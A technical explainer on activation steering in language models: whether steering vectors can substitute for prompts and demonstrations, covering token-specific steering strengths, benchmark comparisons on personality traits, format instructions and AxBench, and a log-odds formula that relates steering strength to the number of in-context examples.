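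A task vector also contains the contributions of all the lower layers, whereas the operator's w and b at one layer capture only what that layer's attention takes from the prompt. This may be why accuracy fell almost to zero on nearly every task and model when Xiong and colleagues kept only the most important 1 per cent of the operator's layer-token combinations. Keeping 20 per cent restored nearly full accuracy on the uppercase and reversal tasks.

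### Storing facts and finding them again

Reversal and removing duplicates are still single procedures, which a user could state in a sentence. Suppose instead that a prompt lists 200 employees with random four-digit telephone extensions, and each query asks for one employee's extension. The answer then depends on a different entry for each employee. A vector can replace this prompt only if it can hold the whole table and the model can look up the right entry.

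*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that capacity is a constraint here because retrieving any one item from a list requires storing all the items almost without loss, and random items compress very little. Still, the 200 extensions take up only about 2,660 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits.

A model can use part of that space. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, like the embedding of an extra token. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector until the model predicted each next token of the text. With a separate vector for each text, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens and sequences of random words of up to 792 tokens. Most of the difference arises because the model can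 guess many words of a book without the vector. The vector contributed about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words, which is roughly 7 per cent of its theoretical capacity and would be more than enough for the extensions.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model correctly predicted at least 99 per cent of its tokens under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely. With vectors for 1,568 tokens, its accuracy fell from 99.96 per cent to an average of 40 per cent, because a mistake in the first token or two led to errors in the rest. They then added one token at a time to the text, stopping when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. The vectors still held 1,438 tokens on average under this stricter test.

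Reciting a text is easier than answering a question about the 130th employee, because each token the model recites marks the place from which to continue. Tarasov and colleagues didn't test such questions, but they did test whether a vector that holds a text helps the model use it. They put the vector in front of the original text and gave both to Llama-3.1-8B. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses among four continuations of an everyday situation, accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, even though the model could still read the whole text. On MMLU, an exam for which the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector lowered accuracy only slightly.

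These vectors were not trained to answer questions. *Memory Tokens* (2025), which uses nearly the same method, describes it as overfitting a vector to one text. A vector optimised on questions might do better, so the results don't prove that access is impossible, but they do show that capacity doesn't guarantee access. Rewording the questions exposed a similar weakness in Mazzawi and colleagues' weight updates for invented dictionaries.

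#### Why an input vector is not a steering vector

Kuratov and colleagues' vector is a one-token prompt whose embedding matches no token in the vocabulary. It enters Llama-3.1-8B below layer 1 as a separate token and, like any other token, produces keys and values at all 32 layers. How much later tokens attend to those keys and values depends on their own query vectors. The 1,568-token figure therefore shouldn't be read as the capacity of a steering vector.

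A vector added at the output of layer 13 creates no new entry and does not affect the first 13 layers. Those early layers matter for reciting a text. When Tarasov and colleagues prevented tokens from attending to the input vector in the earliest layers, the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking attention to the vector in a late layer had almost no effect, even though the vector received the most attention there.

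Constant steering also makes it harder to select one fact. If the rest of the model were a single matrix R, the output for a steered state would be

R(h + αv) = Rh + αRv

The vector adds the same term, αRv, for every query, so it pushes a question about Ann and a question about Bob towards the same extension. Only the nonlinear parts of the layers above can select a different extension for each question, because their response to v can depend on h. If the facts have to remain available, the cache is the natural place to keep them, because each entry has its own key.

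A model that can recite the table perfectly could get around the access problem by reciting it before answering, because the recited tokens would fill the cache at every layer. But this recreates the long prompt, and writing it out takes longer than reading it.

### Finding out what the change depends on

It is worth checking what the right change to the model's hidden states depends on before looking for the best vector. This check takes a few dozen queries and access to those states.

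To test whether the vector depends on the query, one can measure the shift that the prompt causes at the last token of one query and add it to the last token of another. If the model answers the second query as well as it does with that query's own shift, a constant vector may be enough. If it does much worse, the vector has to vary with the query. Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed task vector with a method that trains a small language model to produce a task vector for each input. On French translation in Qwen3-8B, the trained method scored 64.8 per cent with 128 training examples, and the fixed vector, made from eight examples, scored 49.2 per cent.

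A linear map can make the change vary with less computation. Zeldes (2026), in *Closing the Context Gap*, tried one on two models that make predictions from tables of data. Each model saw only a tenth of its usual examples, and Zeldes added a correction Wh + b to the query's state h at the last layer. Zeldes estimated W and b from 1,000 synthetic queries, run both with all the examples and with a tenth of them. The correction recovered a median of 48 per cent of the lost performance in one model and 45 per cent in the other. Zeldes didn't compare it with a constant vector, which is the special case where W is zero, so we don't know how much the dependence on h contributed.

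To test whether the prompt's effect depends on the query's content tokens, we can first give only the last token its prompted state and leave the rest of the query as it would be without the prompt. If the answer is wrong, we then give the content tokens their prompted states too. If that corrects the answer, the model was already using the prompt when it processed the content tokens, and changing only the last token comes too late.

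Counting may be a task that doesn't fit in one vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took task vectors from Gemma 3 models for 14 simple tasks. On two of them, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, the vectors recovered less than half of the prompted accuracy, even when they came from prompts with 32 demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the model has to keep a running state that the final token doesn't contain. They also found that a linear classifier could identify the task from almost any formatting token in the prompt, although most of those tokens' states were useless as task vectors. Detecting a task in a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the state will work as a task vector, which has to be tested by injecting it and checking the model's answers.

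**Does the task depend on the output so far?** One way to test this is to inject the vector at the end of the prompt and score each part of the model's answer separately. Li and colleagues did this with prompts that asked for a different operation on each of several words, such as giving the antonym of the first. The vector from the final colon usually produced only the first operation. States that could trigger the later operations appeared at the commas in the answer, just before the model needed them. Injecting the comma states alone didn't restore the whole task either, which suggests that the model spreads the instruction over the colon and the commas.

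## Matching a prompt throughout a long response

In Li and colleagues' lists of operations, the model needed a different state at each comma. An instruction that sets a tone or format has to act for much longer, often over hundreds of tokens, and so does a vector that replaces it. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how such instructions affect each token of a response, then trained simple interventions to reproduce those effects.

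### When a prompt amounts to constant steering

Heyman and Vandeputte calculated the prompt-induced shift under teacher forcing, for every token at every layer. They list two assumptions under which the shift at a layer reduces to constant steering:

- **One direction.** The shift at token i is cᵢz, where z is the same vector for every token and cᵢ is a number.
- **Equal size.** The shift has the same length at every token.

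If both hold, and the shifts all have the same sign, one vector added everywhere reproduces them.

The assumption of equal size is clearly wrong. An instruction that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic shifted the layer 16 activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and the same happened with other traits and models. The shifts were consistently larger at sentence markers and at points where the response could become more or less flattering. This makes sense because the end of a word like "wholeheartedly" follows from its beginning under any instruction, but at the start of a sentence the model can still agree or object.

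Constant steering matches a prompt poorly when the prompt shifts some tokens much more than others, even if all the shifts lie along one direction. Suppose that in a run of ten tokens the prompt shifts two by 5 and eight by 0.5. The best constant shift is the mean, 1.4. It moves the eight tokens almost three times too far and the other two just over a quarter of the way. By the formula for a fixed vector's share, it captures 1.4²/5.2, or 38 per cent, of the squared shift.

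The layers also contribute unevenly. To isolate one layer's contribution, Heyman and Vandeputte gave it the prompted states from the layer below but replaced the instruction's states with unprompted ones. Layers that affected many tokens alternated with layers that affected almost none beyond the first few tokens of the question. The layer already chosen for one-layer steering, based on behaviour, was the last layer with a large contribution or the one just above it in eight of nine combinations of model and trait. Measuring these contributions may therefore be a way to find a good injection layer with little compute.

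### Calculating a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but let the strength vary. Their replacement changes a token's state h to

h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

where w is a vector and b a number, both learned. For each token, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the token's current state with w, and add b.
2. If the result is negative, set it to zero, which leaves the token unsteered. This operation is called a ReLU.
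3. Otherwise, multiply z by the result and by the overall strength α, and add it to the state.

If w·h + b is 2 for a token at the start of a sentence and −0.5 for a token in the middle of a word, steering adds 2αz to the first token's activation and leaves the second's unchanged. This method needs 8,193 numbers for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about twice as many as a constant vector.

The formula loosely imitates attention, with w serving as one of the prompt's keys. But it uses one dot product in place of many heads in many layers, and that dot product can only scale what the token receives.

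Other methods also vary the strength, but with a different aim. One rule in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* changes only states that fall below a boundary along the steering vector, in proportion to how far below they are. This corrects tokens that lack the desired trait. Heyman and Vandeputte instead train the strength to be high where the prompt has a large effect, whether or not the token already shows the trait.

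### What training adds

A difference-in-means vector is an average at one layer, and nothing in its calculation depends on what the layers above will do with it. Training does take those layers into account. For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 questions with five instructions and sampled ten responses to each combination. A judge model scored the responses, and they kept only those that showed the trait and were reasonably coherent. They then adjusted z, w and b towards one of two objectives:

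- **Matching states** minimises the squared distance between the steered and prompted states, at the injection layer and all layers above it.
- **Raising likelihood** makes the prompted model's response more probable and leaves the hidden states free to differ.

They also trained constant vectors on both objectives, so we can separate the benefit of training from the benefit of varying the steering strength. Because the training data leave out cases where the prompt failed, a trained replacement can learn to show the trait more reliably than the prompted model.

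The one-layer version has to produce the whole effect with a single intervention. The all-layer version gives every layer its own z, w and b, and trains them jointly. Each layer calculates its steering strength from a state that the layers below have already steered, so the interventions can supply at each layer some of what attention would have taken from the missing prompt.

Bao and colleagues report that even trained vectors steer poorly when their strength is fixed at 1 during training. They say the usual remedy, searching for a strength afterwards, requires hundreds of sampled responses per vector. Instead, they train the strength and direction together, with learning rates chosen so that neither dominates the update.

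### Personality traits

The main test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to make things up. The scores run from 0 to 100 and compare all methods on new questions at the prompted model's level of coherence. The trained versions here all use the state-matching objective:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
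| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, training a constant vector instead of extracting it adds 20 points. Letting the strength vary adds another 25, and steering at all layers adds 22 more, which brings the score just above the prompt's. The extracted vector was applied only to the response tokens, while the trained ones were also applied to the question. This made little difference, because a constant vector trained for the response alone scored 51.1.

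The benefit of varying the steering strength depends on how many layers are steered and how the vectors are trained. In Llama-3.1-8B, it adds 25 points at one layer but only 5 when every layer has a trained vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, it lowers the all-layer score. When the one-layer version in Llama-3.1-8B was trained for likelihood, it scored 45.0 with a varying strength and 44.0 with a constant one. For these traits, steering at every layer therefore matters more than adapting the strength to each token.

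Steering one layer is enough to produce the traits if we accept less coherent text. With coherence allowed to fall to 80 out of 100, token-specific steering at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.8 for trait expression. But at equal text quality, it couldn't express the traits as strongly as the prompted model did.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer version exceeds the prompt by 12 points. Heyman and Vandeputte count this as outperforming prompting, which is fair if the aim is to control the trait, but the excess counts as error in a reproduction of the prompt's effect.

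### Format instructions

Format is a harder test because a program can check whether the response complies. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of instruction, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or answering in JSON, a structured data format. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, with all vectors trained for likelihood:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
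|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A constant vector at one layer has almost no effect in three of the four models. With a token-specific strength, the recovered fraction at one layer is between 0.74 and 1.02. Varying the strength matters far more here than it did for personality, perhaps because a format depends on specific actions at a few places, such as opening a bracket or starting a heading. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to constant steering, since Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 for all these methods without searching for a better value.

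Five of the 12 types take an argument, such as the number of sections or bullet points. The same intervention has to work for both "include two sections" and "include three sections", so it can't specify the number. One could train a separate vector for each number, but with a prompt the user only has to change one word. With these five types excluded, token-specific steering at all layers beats the prompt in three of the four models. The exception is Gemma-2-9B, where steering scores 78.1 per cent and the prompt scores 85.4.

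Training to match hidden states works worse here than training for likelihood, although it was the better objective for personality. At one layer of Phi-3-mini, it scored 29.3 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for the version trained for likelihood. For several instructions, the distance to the prompted states barely fell during training, which suggests that their shifts don't lie along one direction. Training for likelihood can still succeed because it requires only the right output, so it can match the prompt's behaviour without matching its hidden states. However, it can also make the text less coherent. In Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer version trained for likelihood had a coherence score of 82.3, compared with 94.8 for the prompt, while the one trained to match states followed nearly as many instructions and scored 95.1.

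### Five hundred concepts

AxBench tests a wider range of targets. Its 500 concepts per model come from features that researchers found in layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, and the task is to work a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. A judge gives separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the question, and the final score is their harmonic mean, which a single low rating pulls down sharply. In July 2025, *On representation steering*, by one of the benchmark's developers, concluded that steering methods still lagged behind prompting on it. Heyman and Vandeputte have since closed that gap, but only by steering at all layers:

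| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant vector trained for likelihood, one layer | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Token-specific, trained for likelihood, one layer | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Constant vector trained to match states, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-specific, trained to match states, one layer | 0.367 | 0.896 |
| Constant vectors trained to match states, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
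| Token-specific, trained to match states, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.720 | 1.054 |

When steering is limited to one layer, the better objective differs between the two models, and letting the strength vary makes no difference in the larger one. Most of the improvement over difference in means comes from training. In this test, a stronger language model wrote the example responses used for training. The prompted model had no such examples, which may partly explain how a replacement for the prompt could do better.

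In Gemma-2-2B, the winning method also brought up the concept more than the prompt did, but its answers were less relevant to the question. It scored 1.06 for the concept and 1.43 for relevance, while the prompt scored 0.72 and 1.76. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that AxBench reports the best score over all steering strengths without requiring a minimum quality. In its own comparison of steering methods, requiring fluency and relevance ratings above 1.2 lowered scores sharply, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

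### How close the hidden states come

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the steered and prompted states directly, using the relative error. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, every one-layer method had an error above 1 at layer 16, where it was applied, so it left the states further from the prompted ones than no steering would have. In higher layers the error fell below 1. By layer 26, the effects of a constant vector had also begun to concentrate on the tokens whose states the prompt changes most.

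They interpret this as a partial return to how the model normally works. The changing pattern supports that reading, but the falling error is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error is measured relative to the prompt-induced shift, which grows in the higher layers. For example, if the steered and prompted states are 6 apart where the shift is 5, the error is 1.2. If they are 9 apart in a higher layer where the shift is 12, the error falls to 0.75 even though the gap has grown.

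The all-layer version trained to match states came much closer. From layer 10 upwards, its states were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by other instructions for the same trait were, so it passes the test of being as good as a rewording. But this test is easier for a trained replacement than for a real prompt. The training responses came from five instructions, so the replacement learned something like their average. If the states from different instructions scatter independently around a common mean, each is typically √2 times as far from another as from the mean.

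Constant and token-specific steering at all layers both produced states close to the prompted ones, but their vectors at the same layer had little in common. The one-layer vectors were also almost perpendicular to the all-layer vectors for the same layer. Training shapes each vector to work with everything above it, so a vector that works well doesn't show what the prompt does at that layer. To find that out, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing the prompt's contribution at one layer at a time, while keeping the prompt active in the others.

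### One layer or all layers in mathematical reasoning

Long mathematical solutions provide separate evidence on the number of layers. For *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, researchers trained constant vectors by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and compared them with training all the model's weights in the same way. No prompt serves as the target here, but the question of what one layer can do is the same. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics tests, with answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities:

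| Model | Untrained | Best single layer | All layers | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 40.1 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

In both models, a vector at the best single layer achieves about 88 per cent of the gain from training all the weights, and vectors at all layers achieve about 96 or 97 per cent. That gap disappeared for several single layers when the model always took the most likely token. One layer works much better here than for personality, possibly because the models could already reason step by step and mainly needed to do it more consistently.

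The vector for the last layer mostly made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this". Adding that word to the end of the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding word was "Step", and when the model always chose the most likely token, adding the word worked better than the vector. This is likely because the added word appears once, whereas a constant vector keeps promoting it throughout the solution.

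Vectors at lower layers worked differently. Each produced a fairly uniform shift in the next layer, but the shift's direction changed over the following layers until it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Adding an early vector is therefore not equivalent to adding a later one at an earlier layer.

### Where a varying strength is needed

A constant vector added at one layer can affect tokens differently only through the nonlinear layers above it, and few of those remain near the output. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* tests whether this matters, using vectors trained to imitate models that had gone through reinforcement learning. A constant vector worked well in the lower and middle layers but badly near the output, while updating the weights of a single layer worked at any depth.

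The researchers then let the strength of one fixed direction depend on the token's state. This improved results at all four late layers they tried. A control with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not improve them, so the gain came from adapting the strength to each token's state, not from the extra parameters. In the late layers, most of the learned strengths were close to 0 or 1, effectively switching the direction on for some tokens and off for others. In lower layers, the strengths varied widely.

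How well constant vectors worked also depended on the target. Using one vector per layer recovered more than 85 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks, but did much worse when the target model had been trained in other ways and its outputs were further from the original model's. Constant vectors may also struggle to reproduce the effect of a prompt that changes the responses drastically.

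Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared constant and varying strengths using the same extracted directions, applied at every layer. Their formula for the strength is c·h + b, with no ReLU, so it can be negative. They learned c and b for each layer from ten example answers per task. These are scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where only the last column uses a prompt that specifies the task:

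| Task | No steering | Constant strength | Varying strength | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5 | 92 | 96 | 94 |
| Ornate vocabulary | 7 | 69 | 89 | 85 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 32 | 30 | 88 | 90 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 38 | 51 | 77 | 96 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0 | 10 | 96 | 98 |

A constant strength is enough for sentiment. On average over four models, it did slightly better than a varying one for ornate vocabulary. Mathematics, translation and avoiding repetition gained most from a varying strength, but varying the strength doesn't always help. In Llama-3.2-1B, translation scored 21 with a constant strength, 8 with a varying one and 46 with the prompt.

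Not all of this gain comes from adapting the strength to each token. The constant method uses one tuned number for the whole model, while the varying method uses about 131,000 trained numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. When random directions replaced the extracted ones, that model averaged 63.1 over 11 tasks with a varying strength and 24.7 with a constant one. The learned strengths must therefore contain much of the information about the task. When Hsu and colleagues adapted the steering without such training, using a classifier at each layer to decide when to steer, scores were about the same as with a constant strength.

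Another of their tests required opposite effects within one response. The model had to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy, all in JSON, and steering had to make the first version negative and the second positive. With one sentiment vector per layer, the varying strength achieved both and left the copy almost unchanged. A constant strength could not do this because its sign pushes the whole response toward the same sentiment. Large constant values also broke the JSON format. Heyman and Vandeputte's formula could not switch sentiment this way either, because its ReLU prevents the strength from changing sign.

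## Setting the strength: how much steering equals how many examples

Heyman and Vandeputte, like Hsu and colleagues, use a trained function to set the strength for each token. With a constant vector, the user has to pick a single strength. If the vector replaces a set of demonstrations, it would help to know how many demonstrations that strength is equivalent to. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula relating the two. It applies where the model has two ways to answer, and it predicts the probability of one of them from the number of demonstrations and the steering strength.

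### Adding up log odds

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, 88 per cent has log odds of about 2, and 12 per cent about −2. The sigmoid function turns log odds z back into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

On this scale, Bayes' rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence becomes a sum. Let c be a concept, such as a persona the model might adopt, and c′ its absence. Then

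log odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(demonstrations | c) / p(demonstrations | c′)]

The first term is the prior log odds, before any demonstrations, and the second is the evidence that the demonstrations add. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the answer that fits the persona with exactly the probability it assigns to c. (One equation in the paper has a stray minus sign before the log odds, which would make demonstrations lower that probability.)

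Steering enters through the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. If so, we can read the log odds from a state h as w·h + k, where w is a fixed vector and k a number. Steering adds mv to the state, where m is the strength, written as α in earlier formulas. The log odds become

w·(h + mv) + k = w·h + k + m(w·v)

Steering therefore adds m times a constant, a = w·v, whatever the prompt contains. Because the addition doesn't depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues describe it as a change in the prior. With N demonstrations, the full formula is

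log odds = a m + b + g N^(1−α)

The constant a is the change in log odds per unit of strength. It depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, so strengths aren't comparable across experiments. The constant b is the log odds with no demonstrations and no steering, and is strongly negative for a persona that the model normally avoids. The constant g is the evidence from the first demonstration, and α, here an exponent between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the evidence added by each further demonstration shrinks. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations.

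### Why evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples

If each demonstration were an independent piece of evidence of equal weight, an ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same amount from each, and the last term would be gN. Language models gain less. Earlier studies found that a model's loss on the nth example, the negative log probability of the correct answer, approaches its floor as A/n^α. Adding up these amounts gives approximately

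A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

and Bigelow and colleagues set g to A/(1 − α). They take this step from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which derives a similar term for learning during training.

The derivation is only a rough justification, because it assumes a power law that the final formula doesn't follow. When N is large, the formula makes the loss shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−g N^(1−α)), which is faster than any power law. It is safer to treat α as a constant fitted to match the shape of the curve.

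### The price of a unit of strength

The behaviour flips when its probability passes 50 per cent, where the log odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the number of demonstrations this takes:

N* = [−(a m + b) / g]^(1/(1−α))

Take the invented values a = 2, b = −4, g = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is 4² = 16. A strength of 1 halves the gap that the demonstrations have to close, so N* falls to 2² = 4, and a strength of −1 raises it to 6² = 36. At a strength of 2, the probability is 50 per cent with no demonstrations at all. The same values give these probabilities:

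| Demonstrations | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

How many demonstrations a given steering strength equals depends on how many the prompt already has. Adding a strength of 1 has the same effect as adding 4 demonstrations to an empty prompt, 20 to a prompt with 16, or 36 to a prompt with 64. A claim that a vector "equals 20 examples" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number already in the prompt.

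The effect on probability also varies, even though a steering strength of 1 always adds 2 to the log odds. This raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no demonstrations, by 38 points with 16 demonstrations and by less than 2 points with 64. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of steering for text generation in languages with little data, found that for most models, steering improved results less when the prompt already contained demonstrations. The varying effect on probability may partly explain this. But the study measured F1, a score for classification accuracy, so we can't tell from its results whether the effect on the log odds stayed the same.

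We can test whether the two effects add up without fitting any curve. We measure the log odds for one question under four conditions: with neither method, with demonstrations only, with steering only, and with both. If the effects are additive, then

both − demonstrations only − steering only + neither = 0

For 16 demonstrations and a strength of 1 in the table, this is 2 − 0 + 2 − 4 = 0. A result far from zero would mean that the question has no exchange rate of this kind.

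### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set describes a persona that chat models rarely adopt, and each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a vector that only made one word more likely would raise the probability of the fitting answer on half of the questions and lower it on the others.

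They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 128 demonstrations. In each model, they added difference-in-means steering vectors at the one layer where steering had the largest effect in a preliminary test. For each combination of strength and number of demonstrations, they sampled 100 sequences of demonstrations with a random question and averaged the probability of the answer that fits the persona. The four constants had to fit 725 such averages for each model and persona.

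They tested its predictions by leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and fitting the constants to the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities at the left-out strengths was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the flip point N*, it was 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

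The formula also worked beyond the original personas and models. In Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona, the correlation for probabilities was again 0.98. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show. Another task swapped around the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news, so the model had to learn a new labelling. The steering vector came from the contrast between the new and the standard labels. The model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas, but the correlation was 0.96.

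These are good results for a formula with four constants, but a high correlation is a lenient standard. Predictions that were all half the true value would still have a correlation of 1. Many of the measured probabilities were also easy to predict, because the models adopted the personas quickly and the values were close to 1. The flip point is a harder test because it depends on where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In most cases, the strengths left out of the fitting lay between strengths that were included, so the test provides little evidence about strengths outside that range.

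Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages, which they note it describes better than the raw data. Averaging can also distort the fitted constants. Suppose two questions have log odds of 4 and −4, so that their average probability is 50 per cent. If steering adds 2 to each, the probabilities become 99.8 and 12 per cent, which average 56 per cent. The log odds of the average have then risen by only 0.23. The fitted exchange rate may therefore hold for the set as a whole without being correct for any individual question.

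A good fit also doesn't establish that the model is doing Bayesian inference. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a rival Bayesian formula, in which evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of examples, multiplied by a fitted efficiency, against three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. On small models trained on synthetic data, all four fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of 2.7 to 2.8 per cent of the average probability. The Bayesian formula was more accurate at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5 per cent, with an error of 4.9 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for the next best.

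If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same on average when it receives further examples sampled from those predictions. In an older test, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that this held for short sequences but that predictions drifted in longer ones. The formula can still be useful for choosing a strength, even if the model doesn't arrive at its answers by Bayesian inference.

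### Where the exchange breaks down

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the log odds roughly in proportion to its strength, for strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond a threshold that differed between personas, the probability moved towards 50 per cent. This happened even with very long prompts, although the formula predicts near certainty when a large positive strength is combined with many demonstrations. Steering that is too strong therefore also destroys the effect of the demonstrations.

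Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose a formula that allows for this breakdown. They fit the log odds as

(a m + β) D(m) + k

where β is what the unsteered hidden state contributes, k is a constant, and D(m) is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as steering moves the state away from those the model normally produces. If a = 2, β = −4 and k = 0, a strength of 4 gives log odds of 4 while D is still 1. A strength of 10 gives only 1.6 if D has fallen to 0.1.

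Xu and colleagues varied only the strength, but their formula suggests why demonstrations stop helping. Any demonstrations in the prompt would influence the model through the β term, which D shrinks along with the steering. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the formula explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in most cases. However, it has nine constants, including separate decay rates for positive and negative strengths. It could therefore fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation based on unusual hidden states.

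Xu and colleagues also measured the total probability the model gave to two suitable answers, one with the target trait and one with its opposite. This total peaked near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The log odds only compare the two answers with each other, so they can strongly favor the target trait even as the model becomes less likely to produce either answer.

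With more than two possible answers, the probability of a desired word can rise and then fall as the strength increases. Suppose that "good", "great" and "fine" have logits of 0, −3 and 2, and that each unit of strength adds 1 to "good", 2 to "great" and nothing to "fine". The probability of "good" is 12 per cent without steering, 42 per cent at a strength of 2, and 12 per cent again at 5, where "great" is the most likely word. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most tokens follow such a curve in a simplified model, and reports the same pattern in real models. The strength at which a token's probability peaks also varies with the context. More demonstrations with the answer "good" would be unlikely to make the model switch to "great", so adding strength is no longer equivalent to adding examples.

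Adding demonstrations doesn't always help either. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied their number from 0 to 16. For broad targets, the first few often provided most of the gain. For very specific targets, adding more helped less and sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the model picked up incidental features of the examples. The term g N^(1−α) can't reproduce that decline, because it only rises with N when g is positive.

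The exchange also requires a vector that affects the model's behavior. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. In the formula, a would then be close to zero, and no strength would replace even one demonstration. They suggest that such a model may represent the concept nonlinearly, or that the vector failed to capture it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which applies the theory to model training, likewise treats the effects of prompts and steering as approximately additive only within a local range.

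### Vectors from prompts with many examples

For one persona in Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors taken from prompts with demonstrations had a weaker effect than the zero-shot vector, though the effect grew slightly as the number of demonstrations increased. They computed difference-in-means vectors from questions with contrasting answers, preceded by 0 to 128 demonstrations, and rescaled them all to the length of the zero-shot vector. If demonstrations and steering both move the model towards the same concept, we might have expected vectors from prompts with many demonstrations to steer especially well.

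Before rescaling, the vector became much longer with the first demonstration and slightly longer with each further one. Its direction also changed abruptly with the first, which suggests that including any examples at all adds something to the difference besides the persona.

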